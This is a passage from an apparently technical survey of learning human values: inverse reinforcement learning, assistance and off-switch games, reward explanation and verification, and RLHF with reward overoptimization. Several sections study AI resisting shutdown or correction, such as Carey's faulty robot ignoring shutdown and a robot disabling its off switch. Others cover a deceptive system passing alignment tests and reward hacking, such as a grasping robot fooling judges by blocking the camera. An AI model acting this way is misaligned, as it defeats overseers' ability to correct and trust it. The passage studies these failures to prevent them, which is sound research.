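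Sign reversal is more troubling because the explanation it produces isn't obviously absurd. If (*p*, R) fits, so does (−*p*, −R), where −*p* is the planner that treats every reward as its negative. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens the program, so the person's true values and their opposite are about equally simple. In the inbox example, one explanation is that the person likes newsletters and chooses well, and the other is that the person prefers the school's messages and chooses badly.

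Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic pair of planner and reward function is more complex than the absurd ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner has to include how strong that bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what counts as a bias also vary between cultures, and even one person's judgements vary with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann present this argument about complexity as a conjecture. The sign reversal doesn't depend on it, and is enough by itself to lead an assistant to do the opposite of what someone wants.

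### What remains when the choice rule is known

Now suppose that the planner is settled, and an observer knows exactly how the person turns rewards into choices. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that many reward functions often still fit equally well, even with infinite data. A well-known reason is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) analysed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It gives each state an arbitrary number Φ, called its potential, and changes the reward to:

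R′(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

The added terms cancel along any path, except for −Φ of the starting state, because each step subtracts what the previous step added for arriving in a state. The total reward for every course of action from that starting state shifts by the same amount, so the best one remains the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that, without more knowledge of the environment, no other change except multiplying the reward by a positive number is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

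In the courier example, shaping can move the reward from collecting the parcel to opening the message without changing the total. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose that opening the message gives a reward of 0 and that collecting the parcel on the next step gives 10. The discounted total is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the state in which the person has read the message is given a potential of 10, and all other states 0, the reward for opening the message becomes 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the reward for collecting the parcel becomes 10 − 10 = 0. The total is still 9, but someone reading the new reward function would conclude that the person values the message and doesn't care about the parcel.

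This is harmless as long as the system uses the same γ. If it discounts later rewards more steeply, the two versions of the reward can lead to different choices. Suppose the person could read a newsletter instead, for an immediate reward of 6. At γ = 0.5, the parcel is worth 5 under the original reward, so the newsletter is better. The shaped reward still gives 9 for opening the courier's message, so a system using it would open the message first.

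Behaviour is also ambiguous when an action has uncertain results. Suppose the person opens messages from unknown senders, half of which come from clinics and half of which are junk. A reward of 4 for a clinic's message and −2 for junk averages 1. So does a reward of −2 for a clinic's message and 4 for junk, and the person's choice to open the messages fits both. If a better filter later removes most of the junk, so that 90% of these messages come from clinics, the averages become 3.4 and −1.4. An assistant using the second reward function would then leave the messages unopened.

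Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these are the only ambiguities left when people follow the exponential choice rule with a known β. The same holds for a version of the maximum-entropy model. Neither ambiguity matters if the system uses the reward in the environment where it learned it, because all the candidates rank every policy in the same order. If γ or the probabilities of different results change even slightly, this guarantee no longer holds, and two reward functions that fit the same behaviour can differ as much as any two reward functions can. This is a worst case, and a learner with a sensible prior might never choose the bad candidate, but the behaviour alone gives no reason to reject it.

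A person who always chooses perfectly reveals less about their preferences than one who makes mistakes. Someone who opens the newsletter on all 100 evenings shows that they prefer it, but someone who opens it on 88 also shows how strongly, if β is known. Skalse and Abate found that, except in trivial cases, perfect choices identify the best policy but not the order of the others. That order matters if the assistant can't carry out the best policy and has to choose another. Systematic errors can be informative too. *Human irrationality*, a 2021 study of biased choosers, describes a map on which a rational person walks away from a hole whatever the rewards on the other side. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which reward is larger.

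### When the choice rule is wrong

In practice nobody knows the rule by which a person chooses, so Skalse and Abate asked which errors in the assumed rule still allow a system to learn the right reward. A wrong value of β does no harm if the true and assumed values are both positive. If the system needs only the best policy, the exponential rule can be wrong in many other ways, as long as in every state the person sometimes takes each action and takes the best one most often. The method therefore still works when people are hasty or careless, but it fails for the tired parent, whose most frequent choice is the worse one. If the system instead assumes that people choose perfectly, any error in that assumption can make it learn the wrong reward.

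Errors about time are more dangerous. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the person's, the inferred reward may be almost unrelated to the true one. The same is true of the assumed probabilities of each action's outcomes. Yet people don't seem to have a single discount factor. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. People typically choose the $110, but once the 30 days have passed, they sometimes take $100 immediately over $110 the next day. No constant discount factor produces that reversal, so the standard models are wrong to assume one.

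Skalse and Abate also proved that an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. That result is less worrying because their proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between everything, and they consider such people unlikely.

### Adding psychology, evidence and learned biases

Adding what psychologists know about human error can improve the choice rule. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A system that accounts for people's tendency to underestimate how long tasks take can infer that the student wanted to finish on time. A system that attributes the same behaviour to a preference for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and might then delete the draft so that the student could write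 it again.

Better assumptions reduce the error. Skalse and Abate report that in experiments with a range of psychological models, the inferred reward was far off when the assumed model was wrong, and closer when the model was more accurate. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that better assumptions help. People often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative, because they include judgements about which rewards are plausible and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Developers can build them into a system, but the system can't derive them from observation alone, so whoever chooses them influences which values it infers.

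More varied evidence removes a different part of the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that, for noisy choosers, observing the same person under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments can narrow down the reward. In the example of the unknown senders, an observer could see what the person does when most of the messages come from clinics. Skalse and colleagues give a general account of how sources of evidence can complement each other, and one such source is people's comparisons between pairs of results. However, none of this determines the sign of the reward. The tired parent may put off the school's messages in every inbox. Asking the parent would probably settle it, but answers are also behaviour, and taking them at face value assumes that people know what they want and report it honestly.

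Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn people's biases instead of having developers assume them. They trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, so that it took a small world and a reward function as input and produced a policy. Then they ran the inference backwards, keeping the network fixed and adjusting the reward until the network's output matched the observed behaviour. To avoid the problem that any reward can fit, they had to assume that the person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also needed one further assumption and tried two:

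- The system knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks, and learns the biases from those.
- The person is close to rational, so the network starts as an imitation of a perfect planner, and training then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

The tests used 8,000 demonstrations on 14-by-14 grids, each with rewards on seven squares. Twelve simulated people made the choices. Six had no random noise. Of these, one planned perfectly and five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The other six were noisy versions of the same planners. The score was the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner would earn using the inferred reward function.

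| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect choice | 67% |
| Assume noisy choice | 80% |
| Learn biases, starting near rationality | 86% |
| Learn biases from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn biases without either assumption | 3% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Without a constraint to keep the planner close to rational, the system fitted the behaviour but learned almost nothing about the rewards.

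Shah and colleagues found the other rows less encouraging. A network only approximates planning, and for a perfect demonstrator an exact planning program scored 98%, against 86% to 89% for the learned planners. They concluded that the loss from approximation was much larger than the gain from learning the biases. Their full results are more favourable to learning. The exact program did best for all six demonstrators without noise, but it fell to 9% for some of the noisy ones and averaged only 72% over the twelve. Real people are noisy, which favours the learned planners. They are also more complicated than any of the simulated demonstrators and may have different biases in different tasks, which would undermine the assumption that both versions share.

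### Whether inspection could settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows only the policy, but if the agent is a neural network, researchers can also examine its internals. A network that has memorised one response for each state has different internals from one that predicts the results of its actions and compares them, even if both behave identically. Causal interventions on the activation that seems to represent how good a result is could rule out some planner and reward pairs that behaviour alone can't.

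They would not rule out all of them. Suppose a network always picks the action for which an internal number is lowest. One researcher may say that the network minimises a cost, and another that it perversely minimises a reward. Both descriptions match the computation, and choosing between them still takes a normative assumption, although for a network most people would find the first more natural.

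Human values are harder to infer, because researchers can inspect the assistant that learns from a person but not the person. If the person's choices are the assistant's only evidence, its internals contain no further information about the person. Inspection could reveal that the assistant assumes the person chooses well and therefore ranks the newsletter above the school's message. The person could then correct it by explaining that they open newsletters when they are tired.

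## Learning a person's goal while helping, and showing them what was inferred

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal by watching them, and usually assumes that they act as if no machine were learning from them. Someone who knows that an assistant is learning can teach it better by explaining, correcting it or choosing an informative example, and the assistant can ask questions.

### The assistance game

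*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defines assistance games between a person and a robot. Each game starts with a random draw of a state of the world and a reward parameter θ, which stands for what the person wants. Only the person sees θ, but the robot knows the probability distribution it was drawn from. At each step, both players see the current state, choose actions and see what the other chose. Both get the same score, the discounted sum over time of the person's reward R(*s*, *a*_H, *a*_R; θ). The robot never sees this score during play, so it has to infer θ from the person's actions.

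In an assistance game, the robot and the person share a score, so the robot's objective is always to serve the person. Only its information about them changes. If the robot instead copied the reward function of someone who wants coffee in the morning, it would try to get coffee for itself.

The score also gives the person a reason to teach the robot. Suppose the person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot, working alone, makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to the person, and one of each is worth 1. A robot that sees two staples, and assumes the person simply chose the most valuable pair, infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each,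 worth 50, so the person gains 4.1 by giving up 0.02 on the first two items.

In the best joint strategy for this game, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5. So the common assumption that people demonstrate a task in the best way to do it fails when they know they are teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated 500 random reward functions on a grid, and the robot learned more from demonstrations chosen to instruct it than from expert ones. The simulated teachers knew exactly how the robot learned, which real teachers seldom do.

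### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a second game to formalize Russell's argument that an uncertain machine has a reason to let people switch it off. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose an email assistant is deciding whether to delete a batch of old messages. It estimates a 0.6 probability that they are clutter, in which case deleting them would be worth +10 to the person, and a 0.4 probability that they include records the person needs, in which case deleting them would be worth −20.

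- Deleting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a person who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the deletion whenever it would do harm.

Now suppose the person judges wrongly 20% of the time. They allow a good deletion with probability 0.8 and a harmful one with probability 0.2, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2. That is less than 6 but still the best option. With these payoffs, waiting beats switching off until the person's error rate reaches 3/7, or about 43%.

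The advantage of waiting comes from the assistant's doubt, and it shrinks as the doubt does:

| Probability that deleting is good | Delete at once | Wait, perfect judge | Wait, judge who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

An assistant that is certain gains nothing by waiting for a person who judges perfectly, and loses 2 by waiting for one who is fallible. If the person is fallible, the assistant does better to bypass them once its confidence passes about 89%.

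Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, if the person chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Waiting has an advantage only if the person's decision depends on what the action is worth to them rather than being random. Deference is not always desirable. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

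Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because a very uncertain robot can't tell which actions are worth proposing. In a version of the game where the robot first received a noisy hint about the person's preferences, it was most useful to the person when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the person's decision is the only source of information. If there were others, a robot might disable its off switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

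### When the robot's assumptions are wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that the theorem requires the robot's probabilities to be right, whereas people need an off switch mainly when something in the robot is wrong. If a programming error made the email assistant assign zero probability to the −20, it would behave as in the last row of the table, no matter how many records it was about to destroy.

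In Carey's own example, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on what the person wants, and a safe action is always worth 1. The system has the correct reward function in 90% of cases, but in the other 10% a sign error makes it count the −50 as +54. The faulty system then takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, even if told to shut down, because nothing it could learn about their wishes would make the safe action look better. The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the game's expected value is negative whatever the person does.

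Hard-coding a system to obey shutdown instructions restores a positive value, 0.9. But the faulty version will avoid the situation in which the button works if it can. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help either, because a correctly working system would then shut down too.

One reply is that the robot could test its assumptions. Smitha Milli and colleagues had suggested that it follow orders for a while, check how well its model predicts them, and defer permanently if the predictions are poor. Carey answered that the check relies on the rest of the model. A system that can't tell a good action from a bad one may predict every order correctly and then carry out the bad action. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether such conditional obedience is desirable. The toddler's case suggests that it is, but Carey has in mind an operator who is right and a machine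 that is confidently wrong.

Later work has mostly specified the conditions more exactly. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) accepts that badly specified uncertainty can make a system resist correction. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot in an assistance game handles shutdown properly if, among other conditions, the person never requests it needlessly and the robot knows what the person has observed. These conditions would be hard to meet in an emergency. Carey preferred a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove it. He thought an assistance game could probably include such a module.

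A robot can also become impossible to correct without any programming error. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a person and a robot building a small structure from blocks. The robot considers two possible goals. Under the first, the next block must go at the side. Under the second, the side and the top are equally good. Suppose the person wants the first goal, but the robot starts with a probability of only 30% for it. The person puts a block at the side. Someone with the first goal would always do that, and someone with the second would do it half the time, so the robot's probability for the first goal rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%. That is still below half, so the robot completes the wrong structure. Putting the block on top would have lowered the probability instead. Whenever the robot starts with a probability above two thirds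 for the second goal, a person who wants the first cannot prevent this mistake.

The robot in this example uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes the person isn't trying to communicate. A robot that expects to be taught can take the side block as a deliberate signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that such a robot can identify the goal in one step in a special class of games, where each goal can have its own distinguishing action. Other researchers had worried that this kind of robot would misread people who weren't trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it at least responds more readily to what people do.

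### From a few goals to language assistants

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, most with about ten possible goals or fewer. The robot has to plan its actions while considering how each might change what it learns, and the number of possibilities grows very quickly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had simplified the problem by proving that the best strategies depend only on the current state and the robot's current probabilities for θ, not the whole history, but even the simplified problem is hard to solve.

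Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, applied assistance games to building houses in the video game Minecraft. The person can see the plan for the house but the assistant can't, and there are more than 10^400 possible plans. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each wrong one loses 1. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its guesses about blocks early in training were wrong and lost points.

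AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. Its neural network estimates which type of block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. A search program then simulates possible sequences of actions from these estimates and chooses a good one. With a simulated player, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the player's actions from 200 to 158.

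The quality of the assistants also depended on the simulated player they trained with. Laidlaw and colleagues tried players that maximise reward with some random error, a kind of choice rule common in inverse reinforcement learning. These players predicted real people's actions far less well than models trained to imitate 18 recorded games by five people, and training with them produced the worst assistants. The best assistants trained with players that combined imitation with planning.

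The assistant then worked with 16 real participants. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then in random order alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They rated the assistants' helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Helper | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant trained by imitation | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
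| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that when they broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed similar ones. The study is small, but it is good evidence that an assistant can learn a complicated goal while helping someone. The study doesn't resolve Carey's objection, because the scoring rule was correct by design and the assistant only had to find out which house the person wanted.

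*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language models through a method called REVOIR. The method prompts a model to propose several descriptions of what the user might want and to weight them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's possible answers to a question and estimates how much those answers would improve the assistant's actions. The assistant asks the question only if the expected improvement is worth the user's trouble.

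In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had other users' preferences as examples. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked less when users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt this way, and asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

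The users in these tests were language models. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was acceptable in 72 of 89 cases, which supports the question-answering results more than the cooking ones. Simulated users are now common because training needs far more conversations than people can supply. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) points out that an assistant may learn habits that suit the simulator and not people, because the simulator determines how the assistant's environment responds. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) therefore trains assistants on simulated users but tests them with real ones, measuring the burden on the user and the quality of the result.

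*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for repeated assistance games whose reward approaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best joint strategy's reward. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The 63% figure is a worst-case guarantee, and assistants may do better on the problems people actually give them.

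### Why a teacher needs to know what the learner believes

In the block-building game, a robot that starts with a 30% probability for the right goal builds the wrong structure after seeing the side block. If it starts at 40%, the same block raises the probability to 57% and the robot builds the right structure. A person who doesn't know the starting probability can't tell whether their signal was enough.

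The same applies to the inbox, where teaching the assistant about clinic notices again wastes the person's time if it has already learned that they matter. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) point out that ideal teaching requires people to track the robot's changing estimate of the reward, which they may not be able to do. (This is Julie Shah of MIT, not Rohin Shah.) They propose that the robot show people what it has inferred.

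A robot can show its reward function directly, as a list of features and their weights. If the list is too long, the robot can show only the most important features or combine several into a broader concept. It can also show behaviour, such as the best and worst courses of action under its reward function, or its choices in the situations where a mistake would matter most. Sanneman and Shah expected lists to work better in simple settings and examples of behaviour to work better in complicated ones.

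They also suggested how to measure whether people understood. Participants would describe the robot's objective in their own words, pick the relevant features from a list, predict which of several courses of action the robot would choose, and demonstrate the behavior it would rate highest. Someone could pick the right features and still be unable to predict what the robot will do. The 2021 work is a plan for an experiment and has no results.

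Showing a person the literal rewards can also mislead them. Someone who saw the shaped rewards in the courier example might "correct" an assistant that was already doing what they wanted. Showing what the assistant would do in several situations avoids this, but the person must then infer the reward from behaviour, and different rewards can produce the same behaviour.

### Counterfactual trajectories

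Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, place their work within "Transparent Value Alignment", a framework in which Sanneman and Shah propose using methods from explainable AI to explain reward functions. Wehner and colleagues' method shows a person two short sequences of actions that start from the same situation, with the average reward for each. For example, a car that drives straight might get 4, while one that swerves towards the other lane gets 2. The person can guess that the reward function penalises swerving, or perhaps closeness to the other lane, and more pairs can help them decide which.

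A program searches for informative pairs. It favours short, realistic pairs that start where the choice matters, differ from pairs the person has already seen, and have similar actions but very different rewards. Wehner and colleagues tested the method on a reward function learned from demonstrations of rescuing people from a burning building in a small grid world. They used a neural network in place of the person, trained it on 800 pairs described by 46 hand-made features, and then tested how well it predicted the rewards of new sequences.

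The network learned more from the selected pairs than from random ones, but the correlation between its predictions and the true rewards was at most 0.60, which means the predictions explained no more than about 36% of the variation in rewards. A large difference in reward was the most useful property of a pair. Shortness did little to help the network learn, though Wehner and colleagues expect that it may matter more for people, who can compare only a few things at once. They recommend a user study, since results from a network that learns from 800 examples are weak evidence of what a person could learn from ten.

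According to Wehner and colleagues, Sanneman and Shah later tested how effective simple explanations were and how much mental effort they required. Those explanations covered only linear reward functions, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features.

### A short test of alignment

Even with an explanation, people must judge for themselves whether the robot has understood them. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) wanted a short test, like a driving test, that a person could give to any robot. They call a robot exactly aligned if, from every state, its policy earns as much as possible under the person's reward function. A robot is approximately aligned if its policy falls short of that maximum by no more than a small amount ε from any state.

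The test assumes that the person and the robot both use weighted sums of the same features. Each comparison between a best action and a worse one then gives a condition on the robot's weights *w′*:

*w′* · (Φ(best) − Φ(worse)) > 0

Φ is the total of each feature that an action leads to, with later amounts discounted. The program that builds the test uses the person's reward function to find the best actions, lists a condition for every such comparison in every state, and discards those that follow from the rest.

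Suppose that messages differ only in whether they need action and whether they are entertaining, and that the person cares about both, but more about the first. There are four types of message and six pairs to compare, but two questions are enough. The first is whether the assistant ranks a dull message that needs action above an entertaining one that doesn't, which requires *w*₁ > *w*₂. The second is whether it ranks the entertaining message above a dull one that also needs no action, which requires *w*₂ > 0. The other four comparisons follow from these two.

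Brown and colleagues proved that a robot that meets all the conditions is exactly aligned in the environment for which they built the test. The proof assumes that the robot chooses rationally according to its reward function, and that the tester can either see its weights, rewards or estimates of value, or ask which courses of action it prefers. If the tester can only see which action the robot takes in a state, exact verification is impossible, since the robot might choose differently the next time. They also proved that two tests can cover every environment with the same states and reward function, if the tester can construct any environment and see the robot's complete policy in it.

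These assumptions exclude some of the most important failures. The proof assumes the robot answers honestly, so a deceptive system could give the right answers and pursue a different goal. An assistant may also use a feature that the test leaves out. For example, if its decisions depend on whether the sender is a known contact, and all the test messages come from known contacts, it can pass the test and still archive the clinic's notice.

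Brown and colleagues then tried a driving simulation in which the program had to learn the person's preferences before it could build the test. With simulated people, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions from the 100 preferences collected. In a pilot with real people's preferences, the test was 72% accurate, which is too low for deciding whether a robot may drive.

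### When people don't know the features

Most of these methods have worked on small problems with features that people already understand, such as the colour of a square or the distance to another car. Brown and colleagues reply that features can be as complicated as necessary, and can include ones that a neural network has learned. They add that other researchers have built robots that detect when their features can't explain a person's behaviour and ask about what is missing. Although the mathematics allows learned features, a person can't judge whether a weight is right without knowing what its feature stands for, and large neural reward models don't come with a list of named features.

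REVOIR suggests one way around this, because it describes what the user might want in ordinary language. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use the weighted list of guesses only to choose questions and actions, but the assistant could also show the list to the user and let them correct it. Even when a guess is right, though, the language model that scores how well each action would satisfy it could misjudge an action.

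## Learning from comparisons and from written principles

Developers of language assistants mostly learn what people want by asking them to compare answers. Since judging an answer is often easier than writing one, comparisons also work for tasks that nobody can demonstrate. Developers also write documents describing how a model should behave and train it to follow them. The values then come from the developer, and the model has to learn what the document means.

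### Fitting a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model usually learns from people's choices between two answers to the same request. To connect those choices with *r*, the number that the reward model gives an answer, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

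The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If A's reward is higher by 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), so people should prefer A 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. This is the exponential choice rule of inverse reinforcement learning with β fixed at 1, applied to whole answers.

The training program adjusts the reward model to make people's choices more probable. Suppose someone prefers an email assistant that kept a clinic's notice to one that archived it, but the reward model scores archiving higher by 1. The model therefore gives the person's choice a probability of 27%, and the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, is 1.31. If training reverses the gap, the loss falls to 0.31. Adding 5 to both scores wouldn't change the probability or the loss, so comparing answers to one request doesn't determine whether its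 best answer is better than the best answer to another request.

The formula also implies that people almost never choose wrongly when the gap is large, but tired people sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random. This corrects for slips but not for consistent errors. If people regularly prefer the more flattering answer, the reward model learns to score flattery highly.

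### Optimising the policy, with or without a reward model

Once the reward model is ready, the training program usually adjusts the policy to maximise the average reward minus a penalty:

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − λ × KL(π, π₀)

Here *x* is the request, *y* is the answer, π is the policy in training and π₀ is the model it started from. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)] over π's answers. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed and grows as the policy moves away from π₀. Developers include the penalty because the reward model was trained mostly on answers like those of the starting model, and its scores for other answers are less reliable. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

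This problem has an exact solution:

π(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / λ) / Z(*x*)

Z(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model keeps a clinic's notice 20% of the time, and the reward for keeping it is 1 higher than the reward for not keeping it. With λ = 1, the best policy keeps it 40% of the time. With λ = 0.25, it keeps it 93% of the time. The same human judgements can therefore produce a hesitant assistant or a nearly certain one, depending on the λ that the developer chooses.

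Rearranging the solution gives the reward in terms of the policy:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = λ × log[π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)] + λ × log Z(*x*)

The first term is the policy's implicit reward, which is high for answers that the policy gives more often than the starting model did. Z(*x*) is the same for every answer to a request, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two of them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore needs no separate reward model. It puts the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy directly until the formula predicts people's choices.

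DPO is simpler to run, but it gives the engineer no separate network to test the clinic's notice on. The engineer can still calculate the implicit reward from the two models' probabilities. However, any policy, no matter how it was trained, has an implicit reward relative to any starting model that gives the same answers some probability. This implicit reward is the one for which that policy would have been the best choice, and calculating it doesn't show that the network represents it internally.

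### From backflips to InstructGPT

Christiano and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. Contractors usually took three to five seconds per choice. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. The agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because the short clips were confusing, but it beat ordinary reinforcement learning in a driving game because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so the exact scores deserve little weight. More strikingly, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, for which nobody had written a reward function, from 900 comparisons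 that took one of the researchers less than an hour.

The early experiments also showed two ways the method could go wrong. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Its reward model had captured only part of the goal, and nobody was correcting it any more. OpenAI also described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, which made it look to the people judging it as if it was grasping the object, and they approved. OpenAI fixed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to see.

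*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, published by Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the reference summaries, the figure was 43%. For InstructGPT, in 2022, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked answers to a wide range of instructions. People preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and they preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. By the contractors' ratings, a modest amount of human judgement could improve a model's behaviour more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

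### When optimisation goes too far

The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement, and a policy trained for long enough to raise its score will produce answers that the proxy overrates. In the summarisation work, people's ratings rose at first as the policy moved away from the starting model, then fell while the reward model's scores continued to rise. Measuring this carefully with people is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

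They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the program returns the one that the proxy scores highest. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed these curves:

- Best-of-*n*: R = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)
- Reinforcement learning: R = *d* × (*a* − *b* × log *d*)

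The constants *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. If, for illustration, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2 for best-of-*n*, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Beyond that point the gold reward falls, and at *d* = 5 the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

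Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but their gold reward peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting policy. The widely used KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far but did not improve the gold reward at any given distance, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

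The decline must come from systematic errors in how the proxy scores unusual answers. If the proxy were the gold reward plus well-behaved noise, some of the optimisation would go into selecting answers with lucky noise, but the gold reward would still rise, only more slowly. The curves don't show which features of an answer the proxy overrates, so finding them requires inspecting the reward model.

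*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which do not use a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but so did the best-of-*n* one, so the shape of the curve is better established than its equation. Models are known to win higher scores by giving longer answers, but correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

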